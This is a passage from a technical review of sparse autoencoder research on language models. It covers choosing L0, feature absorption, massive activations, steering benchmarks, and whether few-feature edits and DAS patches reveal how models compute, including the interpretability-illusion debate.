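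TopK SAEs were at a disadvantage in the follow-up because their number of active features was fixed in advance, while the gated and vanilla SAEs could use the best of several penalties for each location. They still did better overall than the gated SAEs, except in edits of the indirect object that used features chosen by F1 score.

However, the number three came from knowing how the prompts were built. A researcher studying an unfamiliar task, or training an SAE on general text, wouldn't know how many features to allow.

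### When too few features are active

Setting L0 too low can make each feature less specific, even though an edit then involves fewer features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrate this with artificial activations whose true features they chose. They call the average number of true features in an activation the true L0.

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features and a true L0 of 2. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. Lowering L0 to 1.8 mixed some of the first feature into each of the learned features for the other four, even though training started from the correct solution. L0 can be fractional here because these were BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features over a batch of activations, not the number for each activation. When the first feature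 instead tended to be absent whenever one of the others was present, each of the four learned features included a negative amount of it.

An SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features that often occur together. Suppose four activations contain feature B at strength 1, and three of them also contain feature A at strength 1. The SAE can use only one feature per activation. If it uses B alone, it reconstructs one activation perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on each of the other three, for a total of 3. If it uses a feature pointing halfway between A and B, it reconstructs those three perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 on the activation that contains only B. The mixed feature gives a sixth of the error, but using it to edit B also changes A.

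A larger example had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features. They also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the SAE with separate features isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it.

This weakens the case for judging dictionaries by plotting sparsity against reconstruction, as Cunningham and colleagues and many others have done. At a low L0, the correct dictionary would score worse on such a plot than one that mixes features. A curve without a bend also isn't strong evidence against the existence of a correct L0, because the dictionaries on it may have lower errors only because they mix features.

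An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but less consistently. At an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature example, the SAE still learned many features correctly, whereas at 5 every feature was affected. Mistakes from a low L0 were harder to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE learned the right features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many features were still wrong at the end.

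These results are consistent with the success of TopK SAEs on IOI. The prompts were built from three attributes, so an L0 of 3 should be about right for them. General text varies far more, so an L0 that works for IOI prompts could be much too low for it. Mixed features may be one reason edits with Makelov and colleagues' very sparse web-text SAEs worked poorly, though the IOI tests did not measure this.

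### Splitting and absorption

Real models don't come with a list of true features, but researchers can look for properties with an obvious definition, such as a word's first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) used this property to study hundreds of SAEs, mainly public ones for Gemma-2-2B, and found two ways a sparse dictionary can divide up a property differently from how a person would.

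The first is splitting, where several features share one property. In an SAE for the model's first layer, one feature responded to words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L". A classifier using both features identified words beginning with the letter much better than one using either feature alone. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar with apostrophes. Their apostrophe feature doesn't respond to all of them, and other features respond to those in words like "we'll" and "don't".

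Feature splitting by itself is a fairly mild problem for editing. If the experimenter searches for features separately on each prompt, only the half relevant to that prompt has to change. A fixed set of features for "starts with L" has to include both halves, and a limit on the number of features may exclude one.

The second problem, absorption, is harder to notice. In a layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, one feature seems to represent words that start with "s" (F1 score 0.81). It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A separate feature for "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a small amount of the "starts with S" direction. The "short" feature is about five times as active as the letter feature usually is, so it adds a similar amount of information about the letter.

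Chanin and colleagues checked this by ablation. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they took the "starts with S" direction out of the feature, removing what remained had no significant effect.

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one property always implies another. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features, each with strength 1 on the word "short". Representing them separately takes two active features whose coefficients sum to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a coefficient of only √2 (about 1.41). In a small artificial example, an SAE learned four independent features perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

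Absorption can make an edit change too little or too much. Removing the "starts with S" feature does nothing on "short", because the feature is already inactive there. Replacing the "short" feature with one for another word can change the first letter as well as the meaning, because the "short" feature also encodes the first letter. An experimenter who checks only texts that activate the letter feature would miss the problem, because absorption occurs where that feature should fire but doesn't.

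Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, and sparser SAEs showed it more often. Their measure counts a case only if all the main features for the letter are inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the final position.

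A higher L0 reduces absorption, but letter features in denser SAEs tended to fire on wrong words as well as catching more of the right ones. Those in sparser SAEs tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. Editing a feature that misses words fails to change some of the prompts it should, while editing one that fires on wrong words may change something other than the letter. The F1 scores, which balance these errors, were highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results varied between letters. No SAE feature matched an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same activations.

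### When a stronger attribute hides a weaker one

Occlusion can leave no suitable feature to edit, as it did for most repeated names in the queries of name mover 10.0.

The ordinary sparsity penalty gives one possible reason. If a lone feature has strength *s*, including it in the code at the best coefficient reduces the training loss by

$$s^2 - \left(\alpha s - \frac{\alpha^2}{4}\right) = \left(s - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^2 ,$$

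provided *s* is greater than α/2. With α = 2, a feature of strength 3 reduces the loss by 4 and a feature of strength 2 reduces it by only 1. The stronger feature is 1.5 times as strong but gives four times the benefit. A larger penalty increases this imbalance.

The sparsity penalty probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern over a wide range of penalties and dictionary sizes, and the features for indirect objects were only slightly longer than those for repeated names. They also reproduced it with random artificial features of the same lengths, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to names or GPT-2. Tuning the SAE on this location therefore seems unlikely to produce a full set of features for the repeated name.

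The same SAEs also split the order of the names into many features, although the extra features could have represented names instead. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with different random starting values and on different sets of prompts. The features for order were more similar across these SAEs than chance would predict, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain them.

They also reproduced this in an artificial example with two overlapping clouds of points. An SAE with enough features pointing in suitably chosen random directions had a lower training loss than one with a single feature for each cloud. This holds for any sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data, so changing the penalty or adding more prompts won't reliably produce one feature per value.

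### The number of features available

A dictionary's width is its total number of features, and its L0 is the number active at once. With 216 possible names, the supervised dictionary for IOI needs 216 features for the indirect object, 216 for the repeated name and two for their order. Its width is 434, but only three features are active on any prompt. A dictionary with 200 features couldn't give every name its own feature, whatever its L0. If a dictionary had thousands of features but only two active at a time, it would have to leave out or combine attributes.

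A wider dictionary can have more specific features, although it doesn't increase the number of changes possible at one position if L0 stays the same. A "mathematics" feature might split into "algebra" and "geometry" features, so an edit could change the branch of mathematics without changing the whole topic.

More specific features also provide more opportunities for absorption. In the public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption with about 65,000 features than with about 16,000, and more at lower L0. But earlier work that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite found that narrow SAEs mix correlated features, much as SAEs with too low an L0 do.

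Cunningham and colleagues found that features in Pythia-70M were about equally interpretable across a range of dictionary widths, including dictionaries with fewer features than activation dimensions. The narrower dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is wide enough for editing, because the score doesn't measure what the dictionary leaves out.

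If a study changes width and L0 together, it can't show which one caused the effect. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs make the two easier to separate because the experimenter sets L0 directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the width at 32,768 when they varied L0 in language models, so width can't explain those results.

### Choosing L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure for finding a suitable L0 without labelled data. If features mix the same underlying properties, their directions should overlap more. The measure is the average overlap between all pairs of features:

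$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(f_i, f_j)\right| ,$$

where *h* is the number of features in the dictionary. In the 50-feature example, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with different values of L0 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, small sets of features also worked best as classifiers at roughly this L0. Many public SAEs, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

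Their measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values, and its lowest point was well away from the sharp rise. They therefore recommend also testing on labelled tasks where these are available.

A dictionary may not have a single correct L0. In another layer of Gemma-2-2B, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs can adjust to such differences because they learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and they did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0. In the 50-feature example, they also settled near the true L0 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients.

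An L0 of 200 is hard to reconcile with the first-letter results, where the best L0 was between 25 and 100. The two studies used different SAEs and tasks, and neither measured how closely an edit reproduces the effect of a donor activation. At an L0 of 200, up to about 400 features could differ between two activations, so a correct dictionary might still need large edits. If so, a small edit with a sparser dictionary could match the donor better even though its features were less accurate.

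### The dispute over steering

The evidence on steering is also divided. In steering, the experimenter sets a feature to a high value and reads the text the model then produces. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scored a feature's interpretability by having a language model describe the feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) summarises the result as a modest link between interpretability and usefulness for steering, which seemed strongest in JumpReLU SAEs with a low L0.

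This suggested that SAEs may have performed poorly on AxBench, a steering benchmark, because the original tests used SAEs with a relatively high L0. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore tried some of the sparsest public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B-it, which have 131,000 features and an L0 of about 10.

They also chose the features differently. They matched each feature to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each site, they filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept at most the 50 best matches. They then set each chosen feature to a fixed strength at every token while the model answered 20 unrelated instructions, and selected the best strength for each feature separately.

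Steering improved substantially over the original AxBench results. With tags from several of the sites, it was about as good as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but still worse than asking the model to mention the topic. When Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the test with less sparse SAEs, performance changed little, and they conclude that a low L0 may not be crucial. How they chose and labelled features and tuned the strength probably explains more of the improvement than sparsity does.

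The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because one concerns how well interpretability predicts a feature's usefulness and the other how well a selected group of features performs. Interpretability could predict usefulness better in sparse dictionaries even if both kinds of dictionary contain 50 good features. Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison also covers only two layers of one model. They couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with public SAEs.

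Their success at an L0 of about 10 is harder to reconcile with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that a low L0 may explain disappointing steering results. If a feature mixes several properties, raising it could push the model towards combinations that never occur in text, such as an animal that is a dog, a cat and a fish at once. One explanation is that selecting the best 50 features avoids the worst mixtures. Another is that mixed features can still score well on AxBench, since a "baseball" feature that also includes other sports may still make the model write about baseball.

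AxBench scores are a poor guide to how fine an edit is. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic, and the final score is their harmonic mean. In one test, the edited model had to say "good evening" in French while the experimenters raised a feature for alcohol. It gave the right translation and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2, because including the topic raises the score, and the score doesn't measure whether the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same.

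## Do few-feature edits work in larger models and on other tasks?

Few-feature edits work in larger models on some tasks but not others. In Gemma-2-2B, changing a single feature often makes "are" more likely than "is" in the model's output, or the reverse. On IOI, a fixed set of five features changed the answer on about 12% of prompts in GPT-2 small, and on less than 4% in seven other models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters.

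Both results come from Delisle and Tan, who found that a few very large activations can put the wrong features at the top of an importance ranking. An experimenter who picks features from that ranking may conclude that the dictionary is useless for editing when only the ranking is wrong.

### Massive activations

Many language models have what researchers call massive activations, which are residual stream values at a small share of tokens that are far larger than elsewhere. They point in nearly the same direction each time, so one direction can account for most of the variance. In GPT-2, they occur mainly at the first token of a text, and leaving out that token lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays above 99% even without the first token, so other tokens must have them too.

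The model depends on this direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's amount of it with the overall average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token. They link the direction to attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads attend to when nothing else in the text is relevant.

An SAE has to reproduce the dominant direction to get a low reconstruction error. One feature pointing that way would be enough, but TopK training doesn't favor this solution. In an earlier example, the features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a coefficient of 5, added up to (8, 0). In three dimensions, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) add up to (8, 0, 0) with the same coefficients, and so do (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Two training runs could learn different pairs, and a feature from one pair has a cosine of only 0.64 with either feature from the other. Delisle and Tan prove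 that infinitely many such solutions exist.

Real SAEs use far more than two features to represent the dominant direction. On GPT-2's massive-activation tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with that direction, leaving almost none to represent the rest of the activation.

An ordinary sparsity penalty discourages these combinations. The two coefficients in the example add up to 10, whereas a single feature along the dominant direction needs a coefficient of only 8. TopK SAEs lack this penalty, but those in the earlier IOI tests on GPT-2 were trained on individual attention heads, so the problem may not have affected them.

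*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes another way outliers can harm a dictionary. If some entries of the activation have a large average compared with how much they vary, many features start training with inputs so low that they never activate, and are called dead. With the same settings, almost no features were dead in GPT-2, but over 70% were in AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

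### Why importance rankings fail

Because zeroing one feature of a cancelling group damages the model whatever the feature responds to, such features look important in an ablation test.

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds to find out how arbitrary the top-ranked features were. They counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, runs shared 47% of all features but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance (78%), runs shared 58% of all features and 87% of the top 50. SAEs with a ReLU and an ordinary sparsity penalty shared at least 94% of their top features in every model tested.

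GPT-2's top features were also hard to describe. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used that description to predict where the feature would fire. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 100 most important features scored 0.47, while randomly chosen ones scored 0.75. The gap was much smaller when the two language models swapped roles (0.67 against 0.71), so its size is uncertain.

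### Two corrections

The simpler correction, post-hoc selection, leaves the SAE unchanged. The experimenter removes every feature with an absolute cosine of at least 0.1 with the dominant direction from the importance ranking, then takes the top features that remain. This excluded only 0.7–3.9% of the regularly active features in each model. In GPT-2, it raised the share of top-50 features found in other runs from 5.5% to 77.5%. The average damage from zeroing one of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats per token, so most of the measured importance had come from features aligned with the dominant direction.

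The other correction, bypass, trains a new SAE without the dominant direction. For an activation *x* with the mean already subtracted, and a dominant direction *v* of length 1,

$$\tilde{x} = x - (v \cdot x)\,v, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{SAE}(\tilde{x}) + (v \cdot x)\,v .$$

Bypass removes the dominant direction from the activation, the SAE reconstructs the rest, and the removed part is added back unchanged before the later layers run. Bypass made the top features about as reproducible as post-hoc selection did. It also reduced reconstruction error outside the dominant direction, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in every other model. In Qwen, the number of regularly active features also rose from 5,098 to 7,638.

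Post-hoc selection is more practical for someone using a public SAE, since it needs no retraining. But neither correction guarantees better edits, because a feature can recur in every training run and still be irrelevant to the task.

### Five-feature edits of subject number

Delisle and Tan tested edits on subject–verb agreement. Suppose the recipient prompt is "The key near the cabinets". The donor prompt, "The keys near the cabinets", has a plural subject, so it needs a different verb. A control prompt, "The key near the cabinet", changes only the second noun.

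They chose five of the 50 top-ranked features by repeatedly adding the one that most favoured the donor's verb on a separate set of prompts. They then edited those five with the additive formula. They counted an edit as successful if copying from the donor switched the preferred verb between "is" and "are" and copying from the control did not. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three SAEs per condition.

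| Model | Original ranking | Post-hoc selection | Bypass | Random 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 0 |

The corrections turned complete failure into partial success in three models. Gemma-2-2B needed no correction, which is consistent with its original ranking being reproducible. Selecting five features from a random 50 never worked, so greedy selection alone can't explain the successes.

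Editing one feature succeeded almost as often as editing five, the maximum allowed. In Gemma-2-2B, one-feature edits succeeded on 64.5% of prompts and five-feature edits on 64.8%. In GPT-2 with post-hoc selection, the rates were 8.7% and 9.1%. Grammatical number has two values, so a single feature can be enough if its strength differs between singular and plural subjects.

Replacing the chosen features with their closest matches among another run's top 50 features changed the success rates by less than half a percentage point. This suggests that the useful features reflect something in the model's activations and not just one SAE's training.

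Success rates in some models are low partly because the measure is all-or-nothing. Doubling the edit raised success from 9% to 49% in GPT-2 with post-hoc selection, and from 4% to 47% in Qwen. If an edit's effect is roughly proportional to its strength, then for prompts that switched only after doubling, the original edit had already gone at least halfway to a tie. A recovered fraction would have counted this partial effect. But doubled edits push features past their donor values, so their success doesn't mean they reproduce the donor's activation. With the original GPT-2 ranking, even doubled edits never succeeded.

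### The same test on IOI

Delisle and Tan ran another test that included IOI and more models. They kept only prompts where the unedited model preferred the right answer in both the recipient and donor runs. They picked features directly by success rate and edited the SAE's reconstruction of the recipient's activation instead of the activation itself. The table again shows the percentage of successful edits when five features are edited.

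| Model | Agreement: original | Agreement: post-hoc | Agreement: bypass | IOI: original | IOI: post-hoc | IOI: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 26.4 | 0.4 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 74.9 | 74.6 | 76.3 | – | – | – |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0 | 15.6 | 17.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
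| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 | 17.4 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.1 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3 | 56.3 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Pythia-70M has no IOI result because it didn't meet the requirements for accuracy and number of usable prompts. The figures for Pythia-6.9B, Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B come from a single SAE per condition, so small differences there mean little. The improvement is clearer on IOI in GPT-2, where post-hoc selection raised success by 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 9.2–11.3) in one pair of runs tested on the same prompts.

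The agreement rates are mostly higher than in the additive test. This may be partly because the edits were made to SAE reconstructions, so any damage from the SAE adds to the effect of the edit. However, the prompts and the method for choosing features also changed.

Delisle and Tan list full replacement of the activation among their controls but report no success rate for it, though one can be estimated. They edit the residual stream at every token, so full replacement would reproduce the donor run exactly. They kept only prompts on which that run prefers the donor's answer, so full replacement from the donor would always switch the answer. The edit could fail only where the model gives the wrong answer to the control prompt. Unless the model often fails on those prompts, 12% on IOI is far below what full replacement would achieve.

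### Why 12% is not comparable with the earlier IOI results

These rates look much worse than those of Makelov and colleagues, whose best two-feature edits to attention heads nearly matched supervised swaps, but the tests had different requirements.

The earlier GPT-2 studies measured agreement with full replacement, and even an unedited model could score well on that measure. Delisle and Tan compare only the two candidate answers. This is more lenient, but an edit has to change the model's preference between them and also pass the control.

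The choice of features differs even more. Makelov and colleagues could search for new features for each pair of prompts, using SAEs trained on IOI. Delisle and Tan used SAEs trained on Wikipedia text and one set of five features for all prompts, chosen from the 50 whose removal did the most damage on ordinary text. A feature for "Mary" is unlikely to be among those 50. Even if it were, it would help little with the names in the test, because the prompts used to choose features contain different words from the test prompts. The low IOI rates show that a small general-purpose set of features can't do the task, but other features in the dictionary might still allow a good edit.

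### Changing one fact and keeping another

An edit can switch an answer correctly and still change too much. If it replaces everything the model represents about Paris with everything it represents about Tokyo, the model will give the right new country, but also a new continent and language. A stricter test is to change the country to Japan while keeping the continent as Europe. No real city fits that description, but the test shows whether the edit can change one fact without changing the other.

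*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone. Replacing the full vector usually changes the target attribute but also changes others, while making no edit leaves them all unchanged. If the two requirements counted equally, both approaches would score about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 would not show that an edit had separated the target attribute from the others.

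The benchmark compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn the directions to edit, instead of taking them from a dictionary. Let *W* be a matrix whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. DAS computes

$$x' = x + W W^{\top}(\bar{x} - x) ,$$

where *x* is the recipient's activation and *x̄* the donor's. The formula copies the donor's values within the space spanned by the *k* directions and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Training adjusts *W* until the edited model gives the desired answers. With *k* equal to the full dimension, DAS becomes whole-module patching. The version that did best in *RAVEL* also trains on questions whose answers should stay the same.

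DAS has an advantage over an SAE because its directions are fitted to the change that the test measures. Its score is therefore a good estimate of how well a linear edit at that site can do. SAE directions are learned from unlabelled text, and their appeal is that one dictionary might serve many tasks.

Comparisons with neurons (here, single entries of the activation) don't have this problem. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) used *RAVEL* to test four public SAEs on the countries and continents of cities. A mask was trained for each SAE, and for the neurons, to select which features or neurons to copy from the donor. The aim was to change either the country or the continent without changing the other. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to DAS.

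This is a poor result for the SAEs, since individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. Poor feature selection can't easily explain it, because both masks were trained with labels. The neurons had an advantage in that together they reproduce an activation exactly, while SAE features miss the reconstruction error. Absorption could also have contributed, though this is untested. A country always implies a continent, so a feature for "France" might include some of "Europe", and editing it would change both.

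A learned mask can select many units, so these results concern whether the attributes can be separated at all. An SAE that fails this test is unlikely to do better when the experimenter can change only two or three features.

### Intermediate variables in larger models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark extends the comparison from facts to causal variables, the intermediate quantities in a proposed algorithm, such as the carried digit in addition. Entrants submit a location in the model and a method for dividing the activation there into parts. The benchmark then changes the parts assigned to the variable and measures whether the model's behaviour changes as the algorithm predicts.

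Like Chaudhary and Geiger, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best and that SAE features were no better than neurons. The Mueller benchmark covers newer models and other tasks, so the agreement suggests that weaknesses specific to GPT-2 small or its public SAEs don't fully explain the SAE features' poor results.

Non-linear methods may do better than DAS. In the competition based on the benchmark, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial improvements from methods that used non-linear functions or small multilayer perceptrons during training. Some variables may therefore be hard to isolate with linear directions, whether those come from an SAE or DAS. But a more flexible method can also fit the desired answers in more ways, so part of the gain could come from the method's own computation rather than the model's.

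Directions computed from labelled activations also did better in a more recent comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for controlling the language in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers. A direction calculated by subtracting one average activation from another scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same calculation on SAE features. The scores reflect both whether the model used the right language and whether its answer was relevant. The selected edits were at different layers (20 and 25), so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

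### What separates successes from failures

Model size explains little about whether few-feature edits work, and the task matters more. Agreement edits succeeded on about 75% of prompts in Pythia-70M and never in Pythia-6.9B, but Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the three, fell in between. Grammatical number needs only one distinction, while changing any name to any other takes many features. Changing a country without changing its continent requires the dictionary to separate two closely linked facts.

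The choice of which tokens to edit can also matter. In Pythia-160M, additive edits at only the final token never changed the verb, while the later test, which edited every token, changed it in 16–18% of cases. Information about the subject may not yet have reached the final token at the middle layer used for the SAE, although the other differences between the tests could also have contributed.

A larger SAE dictionary can make few-feature edits more effective. Venhoff and colleagues tested two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on an induction task, in which the model continues a pattern of names from earlier in the prompt. In the group of attention connections where edits changed predictions most, two edits succeeded on 25% of prompts with the larger SAE (about 65,000 features), compared with about 5% with the smaller one (16,000). With 16 edits, success rose to 40–50%, while supervised features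 exceeded 80%. In GPT-2, more edits did not improve results for most groups of connections. The larger model's public SAEs seem better suited to the task, but partial success still required many edits.

Even a good reconstruction may use the wrong features. In an artificial test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. Recovery rates depend heavily on the setup. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the features when they kept 20 active and 23.4% when they kept 50. Neither test predicts how an SAE will perform in a language model, but together they show why one failed dictionary is weak evidence about dictionaries in general.

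How features are selected can matter as much as which dictionary they come from. In GPT-2, excluding about 2% of the features from the ranking raised agreement success from 0% to 34% without changing the SAE. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strength-matching experiments by Zhang and colleagues changed the preferred verb on more than half of the inputs, almost twice the rate that Delisle and Tan found. But Zhang and colleagues used up to 12 features and a dictionary eight times as large, so better selection is only one possible reason for the difference.

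Labels help most when they are used to learn the directions. Chaudhary and Geiger used labels to choose among SAE features, but the chosen features performed far worse than DAS, which used labels to learn its directions. Better selection can't recover a distinction that the dictionary has mixed into its features or left in the reconstruction error.

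## Does a successful edit show how the model computes?

When editing a few features changes the model's answer, this shows that later layers respond to the edited activation, but not that the model normally uses those features to compute the answer. The model may never produce such an activation on its own, and the edit may work through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts.

### A route that full replacement leaves idle

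*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when an experimenter patches a single direction. This one-direction distributed alignment search (DAS) edit copies the donor's value along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the output is the second number. The recipient is (1, 0), the donor is (−1, 0), and the direction is (1, 1)/√2.

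| What the patch copies from the donor | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Everything | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Everything except that direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

The first number differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second number can change the output but is zero in both runs, so they call its direction dormant. Patching along the diagonal, which combines the two directions, adds half the difference in the first number to the second. The second number then affects the output, whereas full replacement would leave it at zero.

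The diagonal patch moves the activation less than full replacement does (1.41 versus 2) but has a larger effect, so measuring the size of the edit would not reveal the problem.

### A direction in the wrong layer

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small. On IOI, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers in later layers information about which position not to attend to. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

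The team used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's 3,072 hidden activations, training it to make the model behave as if the two names were in the donor's order. The matrix that maps these activations to the residual stream has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on its output. The team could therefore split the learned direction into a part that affects the matrix's output and a part that doesn't.

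They also learned a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Every direction there can directly affect at least one later module, so they split the learned direction into a part that directly affects the name movers' queries and a part that doesn't. The table shows how much each patch at the final token lowered the logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and a negative value means the patch raised the logit difference in favor of the right answer.

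| What the patch replaces | MLP hidden activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 13.9% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation did not weaken the right answer, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the matrix ignores was removed. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and it was similar (cosine 0.78) to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names.

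The MLP result did not depend on the layer's trained weights. Makelov and colleagues learned a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more. The problem also occurred when they patched more than one direction. A 100-dimensional patch in the real MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%, but only by 17% once they separated the read and ignored parts.

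They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Editing an MLP activation along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction. Replacing the whole MLP activation also had almost no effect.

This may explain an earlier result by Hase and colleagues about ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights. They found that ROME edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is close to an edit along one direction of the MLP's activations. The one-direction edit also stopped working when its ignored part was removed. A successful ROME edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer it changes stores the fact.

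### Are these cases illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that follows this variation will usually include an ignored part. They consider relying on that part normal for distributed representations rather than a sign of error.

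Wu and colleagues make the point with a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third value plus twice the second, which equals *x*. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the real route and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory direction. Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third value and find that its read part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test seems to reject the direction that everyone considers real.

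The 20% figure depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the DAS formula requires, preserves the whole effect, but the same is true of the illusory direction's read part. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of the effect, more than the real one. The test therefore cannot identify the illusory direction in this network with or without rescaling, so the objection holds in a slightly different form. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs instead of one, so its read part is much less constrained and the test can be more informative.

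Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, although GPT-2 small answers correctly on about 91%. They interpret the low rate as a failed search. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can look large when nothing important has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by half.

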